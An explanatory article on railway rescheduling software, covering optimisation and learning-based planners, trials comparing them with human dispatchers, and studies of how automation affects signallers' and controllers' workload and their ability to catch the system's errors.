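Hacon, a Siemens software company, also separates lines from stations in its planner, AMP. The FP1 MOTIONAL posters show AMP on the Norwegian line between Narvik and Bjørnfjell. After a train's departure slipped from 14:30 to 15:20, AMP calculated a new plan for all trains from 15:30 to 17:30. Hacon then tested a second change by closing a platform at Katterat until 17:00. AMP takes at most 20 seconds to produce a conflict-free two-hour plan, even for very congested timetables. Like ÖBB's computing times, this shows that the planner is fast enough to use, but Hacon doesn't compare its plans with a dispatcher's.

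An algorithm that is fast on one line may not be fast on another. *DISPLIB* (2025), which presents a library of test problems, states that no published algorithm handles all relevant cases and gives high-quality solutions in the time available. It adds that very few papers on new methods have used the existing public test problems, which makes it hard to tell which algorithm is best. Knutsen, Mysterud and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Tree Search Strategy for Real-Time Conflict Resolution in Railways*, also warn that solver-based methods may fail to converge on a solution.

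### Learning in a simulator

Reinforcement learning does most of its calculation before the railway uses it. The program observes a state, chooses an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Over many simulated runs, training changes the program's rule for choosing actions, called a policy, so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely.

In the example, the state might be that S is ready to leave and F is three minutes away. The actions are to send S or hold it. If the reward is the negative of the passenger delay, it is −2,800 for holding S and −4,200 for sending it. After training on enough similar cases, the policy holds S without comparing the two plans. This is quick but gives no lower bound on the delay.

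*Towards Autonomous Railway Operations*, the 2026 study that separates departures from routing, explains that a single policy learns poorly in the Flatland simulator because it gets little practice at departures, which are among its most important decisions. A train departs using the same forward action it uses throughout its journey, and fewer than 15 per cent of forward moves are departures.

The study trains two policies instead. One decides whether a waiting train should depart, based on the number of trains on the map, the time remaining and how much its possible paths overlap with those of other trains. The other takes over once the train is moving. At a switch, it can follow the planned path, deviate from it or stop.

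The policies learn by copying a search program's choices rather than by simple trial and error. The search program tries out many possible continuations in the simulator. Before each round of copying, the researchers discard examples from trains that never arrived. For the departure policy, they begin with examples from a simple rule that delays any train whose paths conflict with another's.

### What a 5 per cent deadlock rate would mean

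The researchers tested the policies at five levels of difficulty, from 7 to 80 trains, with 50 random seeds, each producing a different scenario. They report that nearly twice as many trains reached their destinations as with the comparison methods, and that fewer than 5 per cent ended in deadlock, unable to move for the rest of the run.

The new program's advantage appeared in heavy traffic. With 7 or 10 trains, a conventional planning method got the most trains through. The comparison methods also did worse than in their own papers, because the new study ran every train at the same constant speed. As a result, about 64 of the 80 trains were moving at once, compared with 46 when speeds varied. The new program may well be better in dense traffic, but the size of its lead depends partly on conditions the other methods were not designed for.

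At the hardest level, about 40 of the 80 trains arrived and, on average, up to four were deadlocked. The rest had not departed or were still en route when the simulation ended. On a real railway, passengers would regard many of these as cancelled, so the low deadlock rate shows only part of the problem.

A deadlock rate of 5 per cent would still be far too high for a real railway. On a line with 100 trains every 12 hours, five would get stuck in that time. The interlocking would keep them from colliding but could not free them. Someone would have to arrange for a train to reverse, and trains behind it would have to wait or move back first. At a station with 100 trains an hour, five more would get stuck each hour, probably before staff had freed the previous five.

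The rate does not apply directly to such places, because the hardest level was deliberately crowded and a real timetable would have fewer trains. A railway could also check each action before carrying it out. The Italian systems that Lamorgese and colleagues describe use an exact procedure to detect whether a dispatcher's decision would lead to deadlock. If a learned policy's actions had to pass the same check, some trains that would have deadlocked would wait longer instead.

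### Magdeburg and Sydney

German researchers have moved from grids to a detailed model of a real network. Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Towards a Holistic Traffic Management System with Multi-Agent AI* (2025) presents work by the department behind CTMS, the German prototype. One trained model chooses each train's speed and next target point, separately and in parallel, to produce a complete new schedule.

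Around Magdeburg's main station, the program had a success rate of 100 per cent at a single station and 94 per cent in a larger area with up to 41 trains, including cases in which a disruption forced trains onto other routes. The program produced each schedule in less than 30 seconds. It is unclear from the announcement whether the remaining 6 per cent refers to trains, which would mean two or three failures out of 41, or to whole scenarios, which would mean about one unusable plan in 17. The announcement includes no delay figures or comparison with a dispatcher.

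Digitale Schiene Deutschland adds that classical methods take more than an hour for 35 trains. That can't be true of all classical methods, since ADA-PMB uses a conventional solver and accepts any plan provably within 10 per cent of the best. The hour may be due to the extra detail in the Magdeburg model or to a stricter standard for the finished plan.

Hitachi has tried a different kind of learning in Japan, where railways worry about losing experienced staff. *Railway Traffic Management Systems by Machine Learning*, by Toyama, Kobayashi and colleagues, describes a program that learns from records of how control staff handled past disruptions. A conventional program then checks each plan against the traffic rules and triggers a new calculation if it finds a violation. In a trial on data from Sydney's T4 line, the system planned the recovery from a two-hour interruption in about 10 seconds.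 The system is meant to reproduce the staff's expertise, and Toyama and colleagues do not test whether its plans are better than the staff's.

### Savings against a plan or a rule

The French railway SNCF and Université Gustave Eiffel report some of the largest savings in the FP1 MOTIONAL posters. Their optimisation program controlled simulated trains in a closed loop, in which the simulator reported the traffic, carried out the program's decisions and reported the new situation. The program could change the order of trains and their local routes.

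In two complex cases, the program reduced delay by 50 to 60 per cent on average compared with applying the original plan. One case covered three hours at Paris Saint-Lazare, with 27 platforms and around 100 trains an hour. This is good evidence that the method can cope with a large, dense station. But it does not show whether the program reschedules better than dispatchers, who do not simply keep to the plan when trains are late.

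Suppose the original plan would cause 100 minutes of delay and the program reduces this to 45. If a dispatcher would have reduced it to 60, the program's plan has 25 per cent less delay than the dispatcher's, but the program has no advantage if the dispatcher would also have reached 45.

Simple rules are not much better as stand-ins for dispatchers. *A Novel Multi-Agent-Based Approach for Train Rescheduling in Large-Scale Railway Networks* (2025) tested its program in a simulation of a British network. The program scored up to 34.11 per cent better than serving trains in order of arrival or keeping the timetable order. For trains S and F, order of arrival sends S first and causes 4,200 passenger-minutes of delay. An optimiser would cut that by a third by sending F first, but so would any dispatcher who knew that F was much fuller.

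### Tests against working dispatchers

Lamorgese and colleagues call direct comparisons between dispatchers and algorithms very rare. One reason is that a dispatcher and a program cannot control the same trains at the same time. The best attempt to overcome this problem took place in the Milan metro, before a program by Mannino and Mascis went into service in July 2007. The program is described in *Optimal Real-Time Traffic Control in Metro Stations* (2009).

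Engineers from ATM, the city's transport company, chose eight pairs of one-hour periods with equivalent traffic at a terminal station. In each pair, the program controlled one hour and the dispatchers the other. On average, the program did 8 per cent better at both keeping to the timetable and keeping the desired gaps between trains, according to Lamorgese and colleagues. They point out that the station was fairly small and left little room for improvement.

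The test used real trains and real dispatchers, so its result is more valuable than a much larger saving in a simulation. But there were only eight pairs, and Lamorgese and colleagues give only the average. If the program did better in six of the eight, chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in seven. The test also took place at a metro terminal, which has no freight trains and no expresses to fit between slower trains.

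In *Evaluation of Dispatching Algorithms in a Railway Lab Under Realistic Conditions*, Liebhold (2024) compared an optimisation program called OptDis with an experienced dispatcher on the model railway at RWTH Aachen University, which represents about 100 km of line with 11 stations and junctions. She ran each of 20 test cases twice with the same delays, once with OptDis making the decisions and once with the dispatcher making them. The dispatcher had six monitors and could see forecast conflicts and preview the effects of a change, but received no recommendations.

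According to Liebhold, the results suggest that automation has significant benefits when situations are very complex and decisions must be quick. The repeated delays make this a cleaner comparison than the one in Milan. However, the experiment involved only one dispatcher, and its model trains accelerated and braked exactly as the software predicted. The dispatcher also had no crews to consult and could not cancel a train or turn it back early. The experiment therefore mainly tested how well each side could calculate under time pressure, where a program should have its greatest advantage.

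Researchers can also compare algorithms with dispatchers by simulating past disturbances. In *A detailed analysis of the actual impact of real-time railway traffic management optimization*, Pellegrini, Marlière and Rodriguez (2016) worked with the French infrastructure manager to assess an optimisation program called RECIFE-MILP. According to Liebhold, tests of the program included simulations of real disturbances, which allowed a comparison with the dispatchers' choices at the time. The comparison is fair only if the program receives the same information the dispatchers had, but incident records may include facts discovered later.

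### Field use in Italy and Norway

Rescheduling programs have been used on main lines more than they have been compared with dispatchers. Programs by Lamorgese, Mannino and colleagues have advised dispatchers on Italian regional lines since 2011, starting with the single-track line from Trento to Bassano del Grappa. In Norway, a version went live in February 2014 between Stavanger and Moi, a 123 km line with 16 stations and around 100 trains every 12 hours. After every change in traffic, it showed an updated plan, which the dispatcher could accept or discard. By October 2015, the infrastructure manager had put the program on hold until it could invite bids to renew the country's signalling.

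Lamorgese and colleagues report that dispatchers followed the suggestions in almost all cases, which suggests the advice was sensible. Like the 70 per cent figure from Frankfurt, though, this does not show how often the advice changed a decision. Their chapter does not compare delays with and without the systems.

*Prioritising trains next?* (2014), an article about the Norwegian tool, says that it finds the optimum solution in a few seconds. "Optimum" means the best plan in the model. *Optimal train dispatching by Benders-like reformulation* (Lamorgese, Mannino and Piacentini, 2016) reports that an exact method of this kind did better than the earlier Italian programs, which does not show that it does better than dispatchers.

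Railway rules that forbid some solutions can cause delays that are easy to mistake for human error. In the Italian work, Lamorgese and colleagues ran their program on a week of traffic from January 2013, with the rules and without them. Without the rules, the share of trains arriving no more than five minutes late rose from 90 to 95 per cent, and the share more than 15 minutes late fell from 7 to 1 per cent. If a railway compares a program that may ignore these rules with a dispatcher who must follow them, some of the program's lead comes from the extra freedom, which the railway could also give dispatchers.

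A convincing main-line test could follow the Milan design, with several dispatchers and control of each hour assigned at random. If the difference between paired hours has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, a railway would need about 110 pairs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true improvement of 8 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. That is 220 hours of traffic, which a busy line could supply in a few weeks. Oslo would have been a suitable place, since *Recent developments of real-time train scheduling optimization in the practice*, a talk about these systems, describes professional dispatchers testing one for the greater Oslo area before it went into operation.

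### What the models leave out

Critics reply that a program can outperform dispatchers in a model because the model omits the hard parts of the job. Several models do omit such parts. Lindenmaier, Lövétei and Aradi (2022), in *Efficient Real-time Rail Traffic Optimization*, leave out connections between trains and changes to the make-up of trains because their main concern is computing time. OptDis leaves out passenger connections, and the Flatland study assumes that staff and vehicles are always available. Liebhold adds that railways have not yet digitised many local restrictions, such as which types of train may use a particular track.

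Leaving one connection out of the model can reverse a decision. Suppose some of S's passengers change to an hourly bus that leaves the next station at 10:15. If S goes first, it arrives at 10:12 and they catch the bus. If F goes first, S arrives at 10:17 and they wait for the next bus, so each is 60 minutes late instead of the 5 minutes in the model. That adds 55 minutes per person to the total delay from sending F first. With 26 such passengers, the total rises from 2,800 to 4,230 passenger-minutes, which is worse than sending S first.

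Supporters of optimisation can answer that a program could include the bus. The British multi-agent study, for instance, has constraints for connections. But someone must supply the bus times and estimate how many people will change. Dispatchers also leave things out. Lamorgese and colleagues describe them as judging the importance of trains partly by impression and roughly estimating the consequences, often within seconds. A dispatcher who knows about the bus may not notice that holding S will also delay four trains behind it.

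Facts missing from an algorithm's model matter most when they determine the right decision and the dispatcher has time to use them. For two trains at an ordinary junction, a simple model may contain nearly everything relevant. After a line closure, whether a plan is possible may depend on crews, vehicles and replacement buses, and none of the direct comparisons in Milan or Aachen tested this.

### When the data are wrong

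Even a complete model depends on accurate inputs. SINTEF, the Norwegian research institute where Lamorgese and Mannino worked, says rescheduling is difficult partly because real-time data is imprecise and drivers might not follow the plan.

*Analysis of the robustness of real-time railway traffic management optimization* tested RECIFE-MILP with trains that entered the area earlier or later than forecast. The program still did better than serving trains in order of arrival, a rule that needs no forecast and so can't be made worse by forecast errors. Planning ahead was therefore worthwhile even with some errors in the predictions. SNCF and Gustave Eiffel likewise report that their improvement remained "remarkable" with imprecise data, again compared with the original plan.

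Solving the problem repeatedly limits the damage. If the plan is to hold S for F's arrival at 10:03, and at 9:58 F's predicted arrival changes to 10:05, the next run can let S go on time. But frequent runs can make the plan unstable. If F's predicted arrival moves back and forth between 10:04:30 and 10:05, the advice could change with every run, although the two orders differ by only 200 passenger-minutes. A program could avoid this by keeping the current order unless a new one saves, say, 500 passenger-minutes.

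Errors are often larger and last longer during a disruption. If the estimated repair time is too short, the algorithm may keep sending trains towards the blockage each time it runs, until someone corrects the estimate. That person may well be a dispatcher who has just spoken to the repair crew.

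## What automation does to dispatchers' workload

Rescheduling software adds some work for dispatchers as well as removing some. For example, if a repair is going to take longer than expected, somebody has to correct the estimate in the software, and a dispatcher who does this may also have drivers and signallers waiting on the telephone. Developers and critics disagree about whether the software removes more work than it adds.

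Developers generally expect automation to reduce dispatchers' workload, and INDRA and Mermec expect this of their prototypes. In the FP1 MOTIONAL posters, Hitachi and the Italian research company CeRICT say that their disruption tool moves the operator from "chaotic, manual calculation" to expert judgement and supervision.

Critics object that automation replaces acting with monitoring, which can also be tiring, and that it helps least when the workload is highest. Thomas-Friedrich, Michaelsen and Grippenkoven, in *Optimizing Rail Signaler Disruption Management*, cite a case study of signallers in England, Switzerland and Austria. The signallers said disruptions were so stressful that they neglected less critical tasks. They complained that automation gave them too little support during disruptions, and said they did not need it in normal running.

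### How researchers measure workload

Task load is the amount of work a job contains, such as the number of conflicts per hour. Mental workload is how demanding that work is for the person doing it, so two dispatchers with the same ten conflicts can have very different mental workloads. In *Automation in Railway Operations*, Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues write that extreme underload leads to drowsiness and extreme overload to stress, and that both make performance worse. VTI, the Swedish road and transport research institute, accordingly describes the aim of its work on dispatchers as an "optimised load" in *Safety and behaviour in rail traffic*.

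The simplest way to measure workload is to ask people. The Integrated Workload Scale (IWS), developed for signallers, has nine steps. Step 1 is "not demanding", step 3 "some spare time", step 6 "very busy" and step 9 "work too demanding". A more general questionnaire, the NASA-TLX, averages six ratings from 0 to 100, including mental demand, time pressure and frustration. An average of 30 could mean that someone was comfortable or bored. The DLR-WAT, a German questionnaire, avoids this problem by marking the person's own optimum at 100 on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 200.

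Ratings depend on judgement and memory. After a two-hour session, the last ten minutes may influence the answer more than the rest, but asking during the session interrupts the work. Participants also know when they are using the new tool and may guess which result the researchers hope for. In *Subjective mental workload of Dutch train dispatchers*, Wilms and Zeilstra (2013) tried the IWS with dispatchers at work and judged it useful. They found that scores depended on the working environment as well as the task, so a fair comparison has to keep the environment the same.

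Heart rate and the variation in time between beats can be recorded without interrupting dispatchers. But both respond to movement and emotion as well as workload, and the sensor itself may be inaccurate. *Measuring mental workload with low cost and wearable sensors* addresses sensor accuracy by comparing two cheap devices with an approved medical one. Fowler (2023), in *Human Performance in Rail*, studies how the rail industry could use such readings. The readings are personal data, which staff may not want their employer to hold.

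Researchers can also estimate workload from performance, such as how late the trains run. But a dispatcher can keep trains on time by working harder, so the results may look normal until the dispatcher is close to overload. Poor results can also come from slow manual work by someone with plenty of spare mental capacity. Researchers can measure that spare capacity by adding a minor second task, because people respond to it more slowly when the main task is demanding, but it would distract dispatchers in a live control room.

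### Signallers with and without automatic route setting

The most detailed comparison comes from Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2014), in *Impact of Automation*. They tested six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there, on a training simulator of their own area. Each signaller worked the same half-hour of the timetable three times, in varying order:

- manually, setting every route;
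- with auto-routes, which send each arriving train along a fixed path until the signaller cancels it;
- with automatic route setting (ARS), which also decides the order of trains.

After 15 minutes, a researcher announced that a platform at a busy station had closed. The signallers rated their workload aloud on the IWS every two minutes, and an observer recorded what they were doing. The simulator scored each run against the timetable.

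| | Manual | Auto-routes | ARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Increase | 1.12 | 1.06 | 1.92 |
| Performance over the whole run | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Time spent sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes | 22 seconds | 236 seconds | 365 seconds |

When the disruption began, workload rose most with ARS, as the critics had argued. Balfe and colleagues compare this to "clumsy automation", which removes work in quiet periods but becomes a burden in busy ones. Signallers who had been watching suddenly had to understand the traffic in detail and route trains around the platform. They also had to stop ARS from sending trains there by placing reminders, which are electronic markers that block a route. They spent about 14 seconds per 15 minutes placing them, compared with 2 or 3 seconds in the other conditions.

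Even after the closure, signallers with ARS reported a lower workload (3.69) than when working manually before it (4.40). ARS continued to route trains in the unaffected parts of the area. The workload score with ARS roughly doubled, from near "minimal effort" to just below "moderate effort", so the paper's figure of "over 200%" makes the increase sound larger than it was.

Much of the reduction in workload came from automating routine route-setting. After the closure, auto-routes lowered the workload rating by 1.15 points compared with manual working, and ARS lowered it by a further 0.68. Auto-routes, which do not choose between trains, thus provided almost two-thirds of the total reduction. Performance did not differ statistically significantly between auto-routes and ARS, although it varied less between signallers with ARS. This gives some support to the Swedish approach of automating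 execution and leaving the decisions to people.

The signallers monitored more with ARS, but their ratings suggest they did not find the monitoring burdensome. Half an hour is too short to test this properly, because boredom and fatigue build up over a shift. The disruption was also easier than many real ones, because the researchers kept telephone calls to a minimum. In earlier research, signallers said that ARS did not reduce their workload during disruptions and that anticipating its actions took mental effort. The small number of calls may partly explain why the results differ. Balfe and colleagues also acknowledge that, with only six participants, the experiment had little statistical power, and they could not separate performance before and after the closure.

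Brandenburger and colleagues found a similar reduction in workload among 13 German signallers, who worked in a simulator for about 15 minutes with automatic route setting and 15 without. With the automation, workload was close to the signallers' own optimum. In a parallel study of 29 train drivers, workload was well below the optimum when software controlled the speed. The signallers had only routine traffic, so the study supports the developers' claim for normal running but doesn't show how automation affects workload during disruptions. If signallers are already near their optimum in normal running, removing more work without giving them anything else to do could leave them with too little.

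### A Swedish tool for managing orders

After an infrastructure fault, a dispatcher has to manage orders as well as decide which trains can still run. VTI and Trafikverket tested a decision support system for managing these orders. They plan to add an interface for train drivers, which suggests that drivers are among those who receive the orders.

According to the FP1 MOTIONAL posters, four dispatchers took part in a human-in-the-loop simulation, in which real operators work with a simulated railway. Each scenario lasted two hours and had either a major or a minor disruption. Every dispatcher completed one scenario with the tool and one without it. The researchers collected IWS ratings and heart-rate data, asked experts to evaluate the work, and used a standard questionnaire to measure the dispatchers' acceptance of the tool. They also wanted to test whether these instruments could measure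 workload during operational work.

VTI and Trafikverket report that the tool reduced the workload of managing orders, improved performance and was very easy to use. The heart-rate monitor malfunctioned and gave unrealistic results, so the workload finding depends on what the dispatchers said. The two organisations conclude that the tool "seems to deliver requested effects" and intend to change its interface and connect it to other systems.

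The two-hour scenarios make this trial more realistic than the short sessions in London and Berlin, but only four dispatchers took part. If the tool made no difference and each dispatcher was equally likely to give either session the lower rating, all four would favour the tool by chance one time in 16. Each dispatcher also had only two sessions. If both sessions used the same disruption, the dispatcher could have learned from the first, and if the disruptions differed, one might have been easier regardless of the tool.

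The trial also provides little evidence about rescheduling software, because the tool does not choose between rescheduling options. If a fault delayed trains S and F, the dispatcher would still have to decide which went first. The tool would help indirectly, by freeing time for re-planning. If orders take 15 minutes of an hour and each conflict takes three minutes to re-plan, as in the earlier illustration, the dispatcher has time for 15 conflicts. If the tool halved the time spent on orders, there would be time for 17.

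### More work for Dutch controllers

The clearest evidence of added work comes from ProRail's simulator in Utrecht, where researchers linked the traffic management system to automatic train operation (ATO). *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Lo, Kusumastuti and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. In the version tested, software on the train drives it between stops while a driver supervises from the cab. The software also sends the control room a new estimated arrival time.

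Each of the seven teams had a driver, two traffic controllers and a network controller. The traffic controllers set routes and handle local delays, and the network controller can replan or cancel trains across their areas. The project's poster gives the number of operators as 28, but the full report gives 26 because two people were ill and a simulation expert stood in.

The teams controlled the line from Hoofddorp to Weesp, which includes the station at Schiphol Airport. In the delay scenario, several trains ran 6 to 10 minutes late and delayed others. In the disruption scenario, trains ran normally for ten minutes before a police incident at Schiphol and a points failure at Diemen Zuid. Teams worked through both scenarios with conventional trains in the morning, then repeated them after lunch with ATO on every train. They rated their workload on a seven-point scale after each session.

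| Average workload | Conventional trains | ATO trains |
|---|---|---|
| Delay: traffic controllers | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Delay: network controllers | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Disruption: traffic controllers | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Disruption: network controllers | 3.5 | 4.0 |

Across both scenarios combined, the two control-room roles had a significantly higher workload with ATO, but when the scenarios were taken separately, the difference was significant only in the delay scenario. The highest average ratings were in the middle of the scale, so the controllers were busier but not, on average, overloaded. The drivers' ratings changed little.

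Lo and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to a mismatch between the system and Dutch working processes. Suppose train S has to wait for train F. At present, a traffic controller can have the system set S's route later without changing its planned 10:00 departure. If S runs under ATO, it follows the planned times, so the network controller has to change its path in the plan instead. This moves work from the traffic controller to the network controller and requires more coordination between them. Controllers also reported having to perform more actions.

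The second cause was a lack of decision support. The traffic management system in the trial neither detected conflicts nor suggested solutions, so the controllers had to do both themselves to keep the plan accurate enough for automated trains. They welcomed the better arrival forecasts but considered the system, as tested, unacceptable for operational use.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the sessions ran in a fixed order. Participants said the ATO sessions were easier because they already knew the scenarios. That should have lowered their ratings, which makes the rise more convincing. But they may have been tired by the afternoon, they had only a short training session on the new functions, and the simulator had faults. Only 5 of the 13 traffic controllers and none of the network controllers knew the area, and some ratings were missing. The researchers did not analyse performance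 because of the technical faults, so there is no evidence on whether the extra work made the trains run better.

ProRail and TU Delft have built a component that could provide some of the missing support. It checks the plan for overlaps between trains and adds timing points so that a train slows down early instead of stopping at a signal. It sends any conflict it cannot resolve this way back to the traffic management system. The demonstration produced conflict-free instructions for the trains, but the poster includes no workload ratings from controllers who used the component.

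### Why the findings differ

In London and Berlin, the software took over work that signallers had been doing. In Utrecht, it took over the driver's work but increased the control room's workload, because staff there had to maintain a more exact plan. Measuring only the drivers' workload would not have shown this increase.

Experience also matters, because the London signallers knew ARS from their daily work, while the Utrecht controllers were trying a prototype. Practice might reduce the effort of using an unfamiliar screen, but it would not remove a step the new procedure requires. Lo and colleagues propose either adapting the traffic management system to Dutch roles or changing the roles to suit the European design of such systems.

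The same tool can also save work on one day and add it on another. In the earlier illustrations, a dispatcher needed three minutes to re-plan a conflict by hand and 20 seconds to read a recommendation. Suppose accepting a recommendation takes no further time, but rejecting it means re-planning by hand for the full three minutes. Recommendations then save time if the dispatcher accepts more than one in nine. If checking takes 63 seconds because it includes a telephone call, the dispatcher has to accept more than 35 per cent. During a disruption, checks take longer and the software is more likely to lack important facts, so a tool that normally saves time could start to add work.

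Dispatchers may have a difficult few minutes when the software fails and they return to manual work, and a low average workload rating can fail to reflect this. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found that, in a simulated air traffic control task, participants with more automation were slower to resolve conflicts it had missed.

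### Relief that nobody has measured

Several of the FP1 MOTIONAL developers, including INDRA, Mermec and RISE, claim to reduce dispatchers' workload but report no measurements of it. INDRA showed that its software reduced the number of forecast conflicts, which is a change in task load. Workload also depends on how much effort dispatchers put into checking the software's solutions.

Hitachi and CeRICT came closer to testing the effect on workload. They trained a group of users for a day and had them respond to simulated disruption alarms on a second day. The tool worked and gave the operators the right information about each event and what to do, but the researchers did not ask whether it made their work easier. Asking would have taken little effort, since Balfe and colleagues collected workload ratings with a laminated card and a question every two minutes.

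ÖBB would like one dispatcher to supervise a larger area, but none of the four workload trials tested this. Enlarging the area may cancel out the reduction in workload from automation. In the earlier illustration, a dispatcher could cover 200 conflicts an hour because the software left only 20 of them to re-plan. If a storm reduced the software's share from nine in ten to eight in ten, 40 conflicts would remain, which is two hours' work every hour. With half the area, the dispatcher could just keep up during the storm, but would have only half an hour of re-planning per hour on an ordinary day.

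## Can dispatchers tell when the system is wrong?

A dispatcher who supervises 200 conflicts an hour has to find the 20 or so that the software has resolved badly. Suppose the dispatcher checks every solution, catches 60 per cent of the bad ones and wrongly suspects 5 per cent of the good ones. The dispatcher then objects 21 times an hour, and 12 of the objections are justified. The other eight bad solutions take effect unnoticed. Approving recommendations one by one carries a similar risk, because a dispatcher who cannot recognise bad advice will approve it.

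Dispatchers may miss the system's errors if they lose situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. For S and F, a dispatcher needs to know that S is ready and F is three minutes late, that both need the same stretch of track, and that F will lose seven minutes if S goes first. A dispatcher who has only watched the software work may know where the trains are without having thought about what happens next.

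Dispatchers may also over-rely on the system, accepting its advice without checking it properly. The signaller at Dieburg did this with a much simpler tool, trusting a number display over a driver's radio messages. Zhang, in a thesis on AI support for high-stakes decisions, found that lay users were especially prone to over-reliance when decisions were hard and after they had used the AI repeatedly. Dispatchers would use a rescheduling tool every day and would need it most for hard decisions.

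People can also rely on advice too little and reject good solutions. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a systematic review that found this more common than over-reliance, although the balance depended heavily on context. A remedy for over-reliance that only makes dispatchers more suspicious could therefore add delay.

The third threat develops more slowly. A dispatcher who seldom resolves conflicts by hand gets less practice at judging solutions and may eventually be unable to tell a poor one from a good one.

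### Bainbridge's argument

The classic statement of these problems comes from Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator keeps the rest, and also has to monitor the automation and take over when it fails.
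2. Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Knowledge of how a process behaves develops only through using it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is not enough.
3. Taking over also requires an up-to-date mental picture, which takes time to build. Operators of manual plants might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get one.
4. Even a motivated person cannot watch a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour and stay attentive.
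5. A computer can make fully specified decisions faster than a person and take more factors into account. Nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules, so the operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable.
6. When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, and the operator needs more skill than usual.

Bainbridge concluded that automation leaves operators with a task that only someone already in control could do. The most successful systems rarely need intervention, so they may require the most operator training. She added that the first operators of an automated plant still have the skills they learned from manual control, but later generations will not. A railway could therefore have good results for years before the loss of skills became apparent.

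The point about attention doesn't apply well to current British signalling. Signallers with automatic route setting (ARS) intervened about every minute and a half, which gives them regular practice and a reason to keep watching. The point would apply better if the software improved enough that they intervened only once a shift.

Checking the software's calculations is a more serious problem, because no dispatcher can repeat ADA-PMB's calculation for a whole area in 20 seconds. But they don't need to, because the solver's lower bound already shows how far, at most, the plan can be from the best one in the model. The dispatcher can instead check the facts the model relies on, which takes no calculation. For example, they can phone F's driver to ask whether the train will arrive at 10:03. This is feasible only if the screen shows that the advice depends on that arrival time.

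Bainbridge also suggested making the computer decide by methods and at a pace that the operator can follow, even if that is less efficient. The simpler rules that DB InfraGO rejected, which resolve conflicts between two trains at a time, would be easier to follow than ADA-PMB. A railway that wants dispatchers to follow every step may have to accept worse plans.

She also warned that automation can hide a fault by compensating for it. If a train with a failing motor loses a minute between each pair of stations, software could keep rescheduling other trains around it. Each change would look reasonable, so dispatchers might not notice the pattern until the train stopped.

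### What signallers trusted

Balfe and colleagues studied how signallers' trust in ARS relates to the way they use it. They observed signallers at eight workstations in four signalling centres between 4.30 and 6 pm. Every five seconds, an observer recorded whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling ("quiet time"). The signallers then rated 19 statements about ARS, such as "I understand how ARS works", on a five-point scale.

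Traffic at each workstation was nearly the same every day at that hour, so the researchers could compare signallers who had worked at the same workstation and sort them into low, medium and high groups for monitoring, intervening and quiet time.

Signallers spent an average of 48 per cent of their time monitoring, and sat back for more than half of that time. They often intervened after sitting back, so they were still taking in information. No one left the workstation for as long as three minutes. This suggests that experienced staff can relax without losing track of the traffic, at least for 90 minutes in mostly smooth conditions.

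Most of the signallers thought ARS was less competent than they were, but their ratings of its competence were unrelated to how often they intervened. Those who seldom intervened were more likely to agree that they understood how ARS worked and why it made its decisions. They also found it more predictable and reliable, and trusted it more overall.

This is probably because signallers who understand ARS can predict what it will do. Suppose a signaller wants F to go first. If they know that ARS minimises total train delay, they can predict whether it will send S or hold it, and intervene only if it will send S. A signaller who cannot predict ARS has to intervene in both cases to be sure.

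ARS gave signallers little help with this because it does not show which route it will set next. Of the statements about understanding, the one about why ARS makes its decisions got the lowest ratings. Signallers could query ARS through a keyboard but rarely did. Most of what they knew about its behaviour probably came from experience, and all had used it for at least five years.

The finding does not mean that reliability matters less than understanding, because all the signallers used the same mature system, so its reliability could hardly explain the differences between them. In laboratory studies that deliberately vary reliability, it strongly affects trust. Balfe and colleagues cite an analysis of such studies, which found that automation less than 70 per cent reliable was worse than none.

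The main comparison was also small, with eight signallers who intervened little and five who intervened often. The 19 statements and three kinds of activity allowed 57 comparisons. About three would be statistically significant by chance at the usual 5 per cent level, and nine were. Some of the differences are therefore probably real, but any one of them could be a coincidence.

Nobody recorded whether the interventions were right, which is the main limitation for judging how well signallers catch errors. A signaller who seldom intervened may have recognised that ARS was working well or missed its mistakes. Signallers with more quiet time were more likely to assume that ARS was correct when they were unsure about one of its decisions. Balfe and colleagues note that this could have implications for complacency.

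### When automation misses a conflict

Griffiths and colleagues measured how well people catch errors, though they tested 204 students, not controllers, in simulated air traffic. The students watched a map that typically showed about eight aircraft. They took responsibility for aircraft entering their sector, handed on those leaving it, and had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft would come too close.

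After practising by hand, the students worked with one of two kinds of automation. The lower degree highlighted every pair of aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and the student had to judge whether they would come too close. The higher degree resolved conflicts itself by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher. There were 30 conflicts over three half-hour sessions, and both kinds of automation missed the same six.

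Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the share they resolved. Students with the lower degree raised more false alarms, so their extra involvement also had a drawback.

All the students had practised by hand in the same session, so fading skills cannot explain the delay. Loss of situation awareness is a more plausible cause, and a meta-analysis that Griffiths and colleagues cite supports it. As the degree of automation rose, workload fell and routine performance improved, but situation awareness and performance after a failure got worse. But the new experiment did not measure situation awareness, so it cannot confirm this cause.

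Every three minutes, the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust and engagement from 1 to 10. In a statistical model, the odds that a student would resolve a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75 for each point that workload rose above the student's own average, and by a factor of 1.40 for each point of fatigue. A student who normally resolved 80 per cent of missed conflicts would resolve about 70 per cent with workload one point higher and, if the effect stayed the same, about 43 per cent with workload three points higher.

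Students were also better at resolving missed conflicts when they trusted the automation more than usual. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that higher trust may have reflected a better sense of when the automation would be right. These results are not settled, because in an earlier experiment by the same group, workload had no effect and greater trust slowed the response.

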